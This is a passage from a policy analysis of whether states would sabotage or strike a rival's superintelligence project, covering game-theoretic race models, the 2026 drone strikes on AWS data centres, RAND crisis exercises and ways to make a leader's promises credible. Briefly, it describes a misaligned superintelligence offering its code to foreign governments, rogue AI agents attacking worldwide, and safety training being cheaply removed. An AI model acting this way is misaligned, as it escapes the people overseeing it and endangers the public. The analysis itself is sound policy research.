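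Ambiguity can probably deter, but the cyberattack example, shutting down another country's power grid, is something a government does on purpose. An AI company might automate a bit more of its research every month because its competitors are doing the same, and its own government might not know how far it had gone. The warning attack would then shock people who had not realised they were close to provoking one.

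Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at things that are easier to see, such as factories for advanced chips or large concentrations of computing power. That would solve much of the monitoring problem. But it would prevent most advanced AI, including the useful kinds, and a government would have to threaten force over a building years before it could do any harm. States might find that threat harder to justify than an attack on a project visibly out of control.

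The two sides also disagree about how quickly a recursion would produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would give a rival time to respond even if it discovered the recursion late. Abecassis thinks it could take days, in which case a rival that waited for the recursion to start before acting would be too late.

### Would sabotage buy enough time?

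Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would delay a determined leader for long. The leader could rebuild its data centres or move its training to other sites, and new methods may let it split a training run across many locations. Attacks on software also have limits. Abecassis notes that developers watch a training run closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit.

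Abecassis has also seen the question come up repeatedly in tabletop exercises where people play the American and Chinese governments. The players often sabotage each other's projects, and both projects then continue more slowly. He has not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in a game, though he admits the sample is small.

Mutual sabotage of this kind might not help the side that is behind. Suppose the leader needs another 12 months to reach superintelligence and the rival needs 19. If sabotage slows both of them by 30%, the leader needs about 17 months and the rival about 27. The rival gains time before the leader finishes, but the gap between them grows from seven months to ten. To catch up, the rival has to slow the leader by more than its own work is slowed.

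A one-sided delay would be much more valuable. Delaney's test of whether sabotage has mattered is a six-month delay, which is nearly as long as Epoch AI's estimate of the average American lead. Such an attack might not erase the whole lead, because researchers could keep improving algorithms while they waited for new machines. Still, six months could be enough for a rival to nearly catch up, or for two frightened governments to start serious negotiations.

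Hendrycks and Khoja think the leader's hardware is the weak point. The most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of it, in buildings that are too large and too hot to hide easily, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also think sabotage can be useful even when it fails, because the leader has to spend money and effort on defence instead of research.

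A rival might slow the leader down without actually sabotaging its models. Delaney suggests that China could claim to have tampered with American models. If the United States couldn't rule this out, it might not risk using them in its armed forces, and a decisive strategic advantage depends on military use. But a false claim would become less convincing each time the models worked.

#### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

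The first real evidence about military attacks on large data centres came in 2026, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby. The strikes took place on 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute considered this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

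The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires did more damage. AWS divides each of its regions into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but two of the three zones in the Emirates went down together. Kahn (2026) reported that the services affected included banking and payments. Fortune (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited, unlike earlier AWS software failures that caused outages around the world.

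Repairs have taken a long time. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported Amazon's warning in the first week that recovery would be prolonged. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, taking the whole region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that in mid-September AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. AWS was still working on the other two, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

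So a few drones can put an undefended data centre out of service for more than six months. By Delaney's test, that would be a success if the leader had only one data centre. But most of Amazon's customers had moved to other regions before the company announced that the data was gone, some by restoring backups. The buildings in the Gulf were a small part of what Amazon owns. The company has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

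An AI company could also keep copies of its models elsewhere, but it would have more trouble than a bank moving its work to other sites. A large training run needs a huge number of advanced chips working together, and the company might not have that many to spare. Attacks like Iran's could set it back badly if all its best chips were in two or three places. If the chips were spread across fifty sites, the attacker would need a long campaign, and the company would start defending the remaining sites after the first night of attacks.

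The political circumstances were also very different from those of a race to superintelligence. The Emirates and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons and lie within easy reach of Iranian drones. Iran was already at war with the United States, so it had less to lose by attacking. China would have to attack targets across an ocean, in a nuclear-armed country it was not already fighting. Iran was also not trying to stop anyone's AI research, so the episode does not show how a government would respond to such an attempt.

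The attacks may have changed what people consider normal. Wildeford and Delaney had written that firing missiles at data centres was unacceptable, but it has now happened in a war. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centres in response. If a rival began with a few small strikes, its target might respond the same way, making later strikes harder.

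### Would the leader believe the threat?

Three RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, made this objection within days of the original proposal. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) assesses MAIM as a policy for the United States and China. As Mazarr restates their case, neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland with conventional weapons, so a threat to do it is not credible. A threat to use nuclear weapons over a computing project isn't very credible either. The analysts feared that the two governments would watch each other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

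The milder steps on the escalation ladder carry some of the same risk. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders could reasonably prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" without doing much afterwards, so Washington might mistake a sincere threat for another of these.

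Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would come to look normal. In 1930, most people would have thought it absurd to keep the peace by threatening to destroy whole countries. They say a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. A rival that escalates gradually can show that it is serious without starting with missiles, because each attack that the leader fails to deter makes the next threat easier to believe. But a government willing to prove its resolve in this way may meet another government that wants to do the same.

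A credible threat of sabotage might still not deter the leader. Rehman and colleagues argue that the leader loses about as much by giving up the project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to the leader, and the rival has an 80% chance of wrecking the project. If stopping means getting nothing, the leader should race, since a 20% chance of 100 is better than zero.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leader doesn't have to stop everything, because they want to tie the threat only to especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion. If slower and safer development is worth 60 to the leader, it should accept that instead of racing for an expected 20. This seems to me the best argument for MAIM as a deterrent, but it depends on how much the leader thinks it can win. If the leader values superintelligence at 1,000, the 20% chance is worth 200 and the threat fails.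 Abecassis suspects that the stakes are this high, and that rivals would therefore have to threaten much broader punishment.

Most of the objections about detection, lines and delay concern the second of Delaney's three premises, that China would succeed in slowing American AI down. The third is that the United States would then back down. It might do so because most Americans don't care about a decisive strategic advantage but would care a great deal about a nuclear war. The government could also avoid admitting defeat by saying it was slowing down for safety. But hawks might call any compromise a surrender, and China would have to restrain its own project too.

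If the critics persuaded a reader to cut the probability of the second premise from 60% to 30%, his overall estimate of about 25% would fall to about 13%. The premises also affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

### How the leader could close the window

The leader doesn't have to wait for any of this to happen. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation for sabotage, strengthens its data centres against attack, and makes it hard for others to tell how far it has progressed. The leader could also speed up its work. These measures would make the project safer if rivals did nothing, but they would also make rivals think they had less time to act.

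The table below shows, with invented numbers, whether a rival can notice the project, decide what to do and make its sabotage work before superintelligence arrives. Times are in months from the start of a recursion.

| The leader's policy | Until superintelligence | To notice | To decide | For sabotage to work | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open project | 12 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Secrecy | 12 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
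| Secrecy and dispersed computing | 12 | 6 | 2 | 6 | −2 |
| Open project at double speed | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 |

In the first row, the rival has four months to spare for checking its evidence or negotiating. In the last two rows, if it wants to stop the project, it has to start before the recursion begins, when its only evidence may be chip orders and construction. Countermeasures can therefore lead a rival to attack earlier, as well as make the attack less likely to succeed.

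Burying data centres clearly has this effect, because construction takes years and is hard to conceal. A rival that sees the digging knows roughly when the site will be out of reach. Israel bombed Osirak before the reactor started operating, and a commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that a state could likewise threaten to attack any project that tried to build a large underground data centre. Dispersal is less conspicuous, and a country might do it for ordinary commercial reasons.

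Some analysts want the leader to take such measures anyway. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure while promising not to attack anyone else's. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that the country can get through the transition without a disaster whoever is ahead. This approach is nearly the opposite of MAIM, in which each side's safety depends on the other side's weakness.

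The disagreement is partly about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, with AI far ahead in some fields and behind in others, so that no rival ever faces a single deadline. Building resilience early and gradually might then alarm nobody. He says most reports of Chinese thinking support this, since Chinese experts don't currently see China approaching a point of decisive disadvantage. If they came to expect one, the same work would look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

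Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want the United States to avoid the highest level of computer security, so that China could see what it was doing and would have the option of a cyberattack instead of a missile. Few governments would agree to this, particularly since weak security would also let China, criminals and terrorists steal the models.

Strong security creates a danger if it leaves a rival with no way to protect itself. China could still hope to catch up with a project it could no longer sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja worry more about countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, which might consider outright war if they could neither disrupt the leading project nor steal from it.

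## Would rivals attack, race, steal or bargain?

Russia might have few choices if another country were about to build superintelligence, but China has its own AI companies, skilled hackers and something to offer in a negotiation. China could ignore the American project, try to overtake it, steal from it, sabotage or attack it, join it, or negotiate limits for both countries. Premise 6 is true only if attacking looks better to a rival than all its other options. In this section, the leader and the rival are states, usually with the United States ahead, although some American analysts are planning for the reverse.

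### What a rival has to believe

Each response makes sense only to a government with certain beliefs about how soon superintelligence will arrive, how much it will help whoever has it first, and how likely people are to lose control of it.

| Response | Timing | The leader's advantage | Losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Far off, if it ever comes | Small or short-lived | Unlikely |
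| Race | Late enough to catch up | Large | Unlikely, or just as likely if the leader wins |
| Steal | Too soon to catch up alone | Large, but copying would reduce it | Unlikely with the stolen system |
| Sabotage or attack | Soon, but there is still time to stop it | Large and lasting | Likely, or the advantage is frightening enough by itself |
| Join the leader | Too soon to catch up | Large, but the leader will share | The leader can prevent it |
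| Negotiate | Late enough to reach a deal | Large enough to worry both sides | Likely enough to worry both sides |

A government that ignored superintelligence would keep putting ordinary AI into its factories and hospitals, and would save a great deal of money if superintelligence never came. A government could instead prepare for superintelligence without racing to build it. Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States to do this by developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons and making its own AI industry more resilient.

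Stealing takes fewer resources than racing, but it conflicts with sabotage, because spies who can copy every new model have a reason to want the laboratory to stay open. A thief would also copy any hidden faults in the system, so a government that expected the leader to lose control of its AI would be foolish to steal it.

The AI might even offer itself to rivals. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a misaligned superintelligence could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. A government like North Korea's might find the offer tempting, particularly if it had no other way to catch up.

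Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows the risk of joining the leader. In 1943 it merged its bomb project into the much larger American one and sent its scientists to work in the United States. In 1946 Congress barred Americans from sharing nuclear secrets with anyone, including the British. Britain had to build its own bomb and did not test one until 1952. If this could happen between close allies, China would have good reason to doubt an American offer of partnership.

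A government can combine these responses. Stalin spied on the American bomb project while building his own bomb and taking part in talks about international control. But attacking the front-runner would probably end any negotiations and expose the attacker's own project to retaliation.

### A race between equals

In most formal models of the AI race, countries can race or hold back but cannot attack. These models still matter for premise 6, because a rival that can get a good result by racing or by agreeing to slow down has less reason to attack.

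Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two equally capable countries. Each chooses either a careful pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one will build AGI, and if only one accelerates, it is more likely to be the one that succeeds. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which represents dangers such as new weapons, war, or an AI that nobody controls.

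Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, since the loser can still use some of the technology. A country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of being first. If both or neither accelerate, the chances are even. The table shows the average value one country can expect.

| This country's choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Careful pace | 60 | 44 − *c* |
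| Accelerated pace | 76 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, though they would get 60 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 30, a country that accelerated against a careful rival would get 46 instead of 60, so neither has a reason to break an agreement to be careful.

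The situation changes when *c* reaches 16. In general, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*

where A and B are the values of being first and second, and *x* is the chance that a careful country still beats an accelerating one (30% in the example).

However, in the right-hand column, where the rival has accelerated, both countries lose *c* whatever the first country does. Accelerating is then better by 16 points whether *c* is 10 or 10,000. A very large danger can help two careful countries stay careful, but it gives neither a reason to slow down while the other accelerates.

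Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and the countries earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the simplest version, each country keeps the same pace until AGI arrives. With *c* at 10, accelerating against a careful rival gains a country 6 extra points if AGI arrives. If the chance of that is 10% in each round, a careful country will stay careful if doing so earns it about 0.7 points more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 90%, staying careful would have to earn it 54 points more per round. So a prisoner's dilemma is much easier to escape while AGI looks distant.

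Two countries can each threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. If AGI is distant enough, this threat can keep both careful, as long as they earn more when both are careful than when both accelerate. It isn't obvious that they would, since the company that moves fastest may also have the best product to sell.

### When the other side is already racing

Uncertainty normally makes investors cautious. A mining company that isn't sure what copper will be worth may wait a year before digging. We might similarly expect governments to wait if an AI had a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe.

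Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this need not be true in a race. Suppose two countries have systems that are ready to use, and each system has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, with a loss of *D* for every country. If the system works, the country that deployed it gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Deploying first is worth 60 − 0.4*D* on average, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.4*D*. Deploying first is therefore 60 points better, no matter how large *D* is.

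With *D* at 100, deploying is worth 20, so it is a frightening but reasonable gamble. With *D* at 200, it is worth −20. Both countries would be better off if neither deployed, but each would still rather deploy than let the other do it. Tan calls the set of such cases the "suicide region". It grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because more of the gambles countries are willing to take become bad ones. Tan doubts that smaller AI disasters would frighten anyone into stopping, since the prize for winning would be as large as before.

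The paper considers two ways to reduce the incentive to deploy first. One is to make the winner share the prize, and in the example an even split would remove the incentive completely. The other is to make a government pay for any disaster it causes. Tan calculates that this liability would have to reach 2*D*, the total harm to both players. Nobody could collect after human extinction, but Tan thinks liability could still deter a government, because it can't know in advance whether a disaster would be survivable. It is hard to imagine a court imposing such liability on a superpower, though one might impose it on a company.

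"Preemption" in Tan's title is the economist's term for moving before a competitor does, as when a supermarket opens in a small town that has room for only one. The word can mislead readers looking for a theory of war, because Tan's countries preempt each other by deploying AI first, and neither attacks the other.

### When a pause is in a country's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In their model, two states of unequal ability choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make the technology as safe as possible. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and *C*, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

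In a simplified version with invented odds, the states are equally capable, a safe win is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If one races while the other pauses, the racer has an 80% chance of winning. A catastrophe can happen only if the winner raced.

- If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.68 − 0.12*C*. Pausing is better if *C* is above 1.5.
- If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.2 − 0.12*C* and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is better if *C* is above 7.5.

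If a catastrophe is less than 1.5 times as bad as a win is good, both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption, though again they don't mean an attack. Between 1.5 and 7.5 times, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 7.5, each will pause whatever the other does.

When the states are unequal, a fourth possibility is Subversion. The leader pauses because it expects to win even at a slower pace, and the follower races because this is its best chance of catching up. A responsible leader might therefore let its rival catch up. The leader would know this, and might decide that attacking the follower's project was safer than trusting the follower.

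In the model, a state that pauses can still win, so pausing is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium. The 15% figure is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

They accept that there is little room for a moratorium now, but think it is growing as people become more worried. In one poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. This is useful evidence about voters, but a president or a general secretary might see the danger differently. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence, though this doesn't affect the mathematics.

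### Why the models disagree

The main disagreement is about whether a country makes itself safer by holding back while its rival races. Tan assumes that it doesn't, and the same is true in Abraham and colleagues' model once the rival has accelerated. Catastrophe is then equally likely whatever the country does, so how bad it would be can't affect the decision. In the simplified version of Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing reduces the risk from 15% to 12%, because the careful state may still win. If the catastrophe is bad enough, that three-point reduction is worth more than a better chance of winning.

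The more realistic assumption probably depends on how close the race is. A leader two years ahead could slow down and still finish first, so its caution would make the world safer. A country two years behind would achieve much less by being careful, unless this persuaded the leader to slow down too. Tan also points out that Abraham and colleagues consider a decision made before the race begins, when each country can still hope the other will be careful, whereas in Tan's model the race is already under way.

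The models also differ in what the loser gets. Abraham and colleagues assume it gets something of value, while Tan assumes it gets almost nothing and may lose its sovereignty. A government that expected to do quite well in second place would be less tempted to race or attack.

#### Adding sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as able to harm each other's projects. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but in a game played once, each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play, and preemptive strikes, meaning actual attacks. Each addition increases the incentive for conflict. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI systems with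 the wrong goals.

Repeated play has opposite effects in the two RAND studies. Abraham and colleagues find that it can help countries restrain themselves, because a country that cheats can be punished later. Root finds that it makes competition worse. A long rivalry probably has both effects, and the result may depend on whether countries can recover from a bad round, since the threat of later punishment would do little to deter cheating if a single loss were permanent.

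Changing the odds in the earlier example of two equal countries shows how a weak rival might compare its options. Being first is still worth 100 and being second 20, but the rival now has only a 10% chance of winning. The comparison leaves out *c*, which both sides suffer anyway.

| What the rival does | Its chance of being first | Value before any retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Races without interfering | 10% | 28 |
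| Sabotages the leader | 30% | 44 |
| Steals the leader's technology | 50% | 60 |
| Accepts a guaranteed share from the leader | 0% | Whatever the leader offers |

Sabotage is worthwhile only if the rival expects to lose less than 16 from retaliation. Theft does better in this example, and the victim might never notice it. If theft is impossible, an offer worth 45 should prevent sabotage even if the rival expects no retaliation, provided it trusts the leader to keep its word. With different numbers, sabotage could easily be a better choice than theft, especially if the leader's computers were well protected but its power lines weren't. An attack is most tempting when the rival can't catch up, can't steal and doesn't trust the leader's promises.

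### What people do in exercises

Real officials don't work out payoffs like this. Some of the best evidence about how they might think comes from RAND's "Day After AGI" crisis exercises. Rich Girven writes that his RAND team has run 52 of these two-hour sessions, using nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. The sessions total more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 people per session.

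Predd and colleagues ran one scenario, Two Moonshots, six times. A facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first turn, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company said it had already reached AGI and asked the government for help.

The players' recommendations depended largely on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. The players had all been given the same reports, but they interpreted them differently.

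Many of their practical suggestions were fairly ordinary. They often proposed more investment and looser energy regulations, and they discussed giving AI companies access to private or classified data. They also discussed whether to believe the Chinese timetable and the American company's claim. A real government would face the same question and might have to act before it could answer it.

In a second scenario, Robot Insurgency, the main problem is a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents rather than a rival state. Predd and colleagues ran it four times, asking players to respond as the president's most senior security advisers.

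These exercises are better evidence of how Americans argue than of what any government would do. The players had only two hours and were all advising an American president, so the results can't show how Chinese leaders would react if an American company announced that it had built AGI.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do could make preventive action especially tempting, but could also discourage leaders from taking large risks over a danger they can't measure. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the competition more stable by shortening this period of uncertainty. That might work if AGI turned out not to give its owner a decisive advantage, but if it did, faster development would leave rivals less time to respond peacefully.

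### What Washington and Beijing want

American analysts increasingly consider that the United States may be the frightened rival. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government rehearse acting against a Chinese AGI project to work out when and how it would intervene. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI if China builds it first.

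The same list includes keeping American technology out of Chinese AI projects and opening diplomatic channels with Beijing, so CNAS wants Washington to be ready to race, steal, attack and negotiate. It makes sense to plan an intervention before a crisis, when there is time to notice if the plan won't work. But Chinese officials can read these recommendations too, and they may suspect that a rehearsal is preparation for a real intervention.

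CNAS doesn't assume that building AGI first would bring dominance. The winner would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons or influence at a lower cost than by other means, and might fail. American analysts who believe this have less reason to recommend an attack.

#### Is China trying to build AGI?

A Chinese project can frighten Washington only if it exists or American officials think it does. CNAS looks at China's approach to AGI in four ways and concludes that it is a messy, changing mixture. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it isn't the guiding aim of China's AI community as it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

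Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and looser controls on technology than during the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China is publicly speaking or acting as if it wants to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-linked actors are almost entirely responsible for the story that China is racing. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain if the government is frightened.

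Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, argued against a moratorium by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Companies can use such language to impress investors, as American ones do, and Alibaba's ambitions are not necessarily Beijing's. But outsiders would also find it hard to tell a secret government project from no project at all.

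American policy isn't consistent either. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues note that his government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government would be unlikely to allow these sales if it believed the race would decide who ruled the world.

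China's lack of urgency makes an early Chinese attack less likely for now, but that could change quickly if Chinese leaders took the American slogans literally. Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race could start one. A country that joined late would start behind, and the pressure to steal or attack is strongest for countries that are behind. The United States and China have taken some steps towards negotiation. According to CNAS, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

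### Would either country go to war over it?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that rivals would attack. Superintelligence doesn't exist, so leaders have no experience of it and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Even if they took it seriously, they might have no way to eliminate a rival's AI programme. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and missile strikes would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country. It is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over something that looks as harmless as a company training a better model.

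They also give reasons for concern. States have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a government would be most likely to take that risk if it could see that a rival's best AI systems were in an intelligence explosion, improving themselves faster and faster.

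Some of the reasons to expect peace may not last. Leaders can ignore superintelligence as long as it sounds like science fiction, but an AI that was visibly designing its own successors would be much harder to ignore. The danger of nuclear retaliation and the difficulty of stopping a project spread across many sites would remain, so they seem better reasons to expect peace than leaders' inattention.

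A war might also begin over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips and which China claims as its own territory. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into a war. China might blockade Taiwan for reasons that had little to do with AI, but American leaders could see the blockade as an attempt to cut off their chips. They would have to decide how to respond without knowing China's motive.

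## Could the leader make rivals feel safe enough not to strike?

China would have less reason to attack American data centres if it trusted the United States not to abuse superintelligence. But a promise not to do so would be hard to trust, because the United States could break it once it had nothing to fear from China (the commitment problem). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war is especially plausible if the leader will not or cannot make such a promise believable.

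A remedy can make the leader's promise binding, shrink the leader's advantage so that it would gain less by breaking the promise, or slow the arrival of superintelligence so that both sides have time to adjust. The leader and its rivals are again states, mostly the United States and China.

| Remedy | Main effect | Who has to trust whom | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for breaking a promise | Binds | Rivals must trust that the penalty would still hurt | The assets at stake |
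| AI and weapons that refuse to attack | Binds | Rivals must trust the leader's engineers | Known systems, with difficulty |
| An agreement not to build superintelligence | Slows | Each side must trust the other not to build in secret | Large data centres and chips |
| A joint project | Shrinks | Every member must trust the host country | Nearly everything, if foreign staff work there |
| Shared benefits | Shrinks, if the leader shares the technology too | Rivals must trust the leader to keep sharing | What they receive |
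| Leaving nuclear deterrents intact | Shrinks | Rivals must trust that the leader has no hidden way to disarm them | Interceptors and satellites, but not software |
| Resilience | Shrinks | Nobody | Some of the construction |

### How much reassurance is enough?

Patell and Guest examine a strategy they call restraint, in which the United States convinces its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if it easily could. Convincing China would be hardest if it were certain that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and want to use it. In practice, the Chinese government would probably doubt at least one of these, so it might not strike even if it weren't fully convinced of American restraint.

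Even partial reassurance could prevent a strike. In the earlier bargaining example, a government that thought there was a 30% chance of a large shift in power would attack a leader it expected to be ruthless, but not one it expected to be generous.

The promise might only have to last until rivals catch up. If China expected to catch up in four years, it would mainly need to believe that the United States would behave well until then.

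### Promises with a price

Governments often try to show goodwill through expensive gestures. Suppose dominating the world is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a peaceful one, and either would lose 30 if China launched a preventive war. The peaceful government would spend up to 30 on a gesture that prevented the war. The aggressive one would spend up to 130, because it would also get to dominate the world afterwards. So China can learn very little from an expensive gesture about which government it is facing.

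A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its promise is more useful, but in this example it would have to be at least 100. Patell and Guest doubt that the usual penalty, a damaged reputation, would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if they benefited from it, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a country that no longer needed them.

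Congress could make the promise harder to break by requiring the president to consult it before a first strike, but the wording would matter. A 2014 bill that never became law covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Similar wording might not cover an attack by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon. Patell and Guest also warn that new rules for secret AI weapons could frighten rivals by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

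Another possibility is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose if it broke its word. Money is a poor choice because the United States could wait until it got the money back and then attack. Computer chips might be better. The United States could keep a large number of them in another country and use them remotely for as long as it liked, while the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone.

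The host would have to be a country that both sides trusted, and it would have to act quickly, because the United States might attack it at the same time as its main target. The penalty might also shrink, because a quantity of chips that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country with superintelligence running its factories. Patell and Guest suggest depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical treasures, but a president seems unlikely to give up world domination to recover something like the Declaration of Independence.

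### Could AI itself make the promise binding?

AI developers write documents, often called model specifications, that describe how their systems should behave. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into these documents. This would at least be a public signal. If every American AI reliably followed the rule, no president could use them to conquer China.

Nobody knows how to make AI that reliable. Users regularly get today's systems to do things their developers forbid, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its safety training. An obedient AI might also help build a disobedient successor. To prevent this, it would have to refuse to work on any new system without the same rule, and so would every system after it. Patell and Guest point out that this conflicts with ordinary safety practice, because people want to be able to correct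 an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. Someone could also use the same method to make a bad rule permanent.

Weapons might be easier to restrict than general-purpose AI. In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent an officer from firing them without authorisation, but these don't restrain the government as a whole. An active shield would have to recognise an attack, but its owner might fake one to unlock it, and an enemy might try to hide a real one. The shields would also have to make up most of the American arsenal, or China would worry about the other weapons.

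A simpler restriction is to make missiles disable themselves when they enter another country's airspace. Each missile would have to track only its own location, which is much easier than working out who started a war. But a missile that can't enter China can't be used to retaliate against China, so the United States would also be giving up some of its deterrent.

Patell and Guest's last proposal is a mechanism that automatically shuts down important American systems, such as military data centres, if the United States attacks first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar mechanism, which let any party start a process that would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. A false alarm that restored sanctions would do limited damage, but one that switched off a country's defences could be disastrous,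 and a rival might cause one deliberately.

These mechanisms could bind a government more tightly than a treaty, but Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. The mechanisms also require engineers to build machines that follow a rule even when powerful people want them to break it.

### An agreement not to build superintelligence

The United States would not have to promise anything about how it would use superintelligence if countries agreed not to build it. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an agreement is realistic because a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does.

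In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these values, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that the other will too. Inspections could therefore work even if they were far from perfect.

The result depends on valuing building superintelligence alone at 2. Katzke and Futerman think that building it alone would be nearly as bad as racing, because the builder might start a war, lose control of the system, or lose its democracy to the few people who controlled the system. A government that trusted its scientists and itself might set the value at 9, and would then hold back only if it were more than 50% sure that the other side would too. At 9.9, it would have to be about 91% sure.

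Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the United States would build superintelligence despite the danger. It believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead and that there is a 20% chance China will build superintelligence if it doesn't, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. An agreement would change its decision only by reducing the chance of China building superintelligence to less than 10%, and whether an agreement could do that depends on what inspectors can see.

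#### Why AI is hard to inspect

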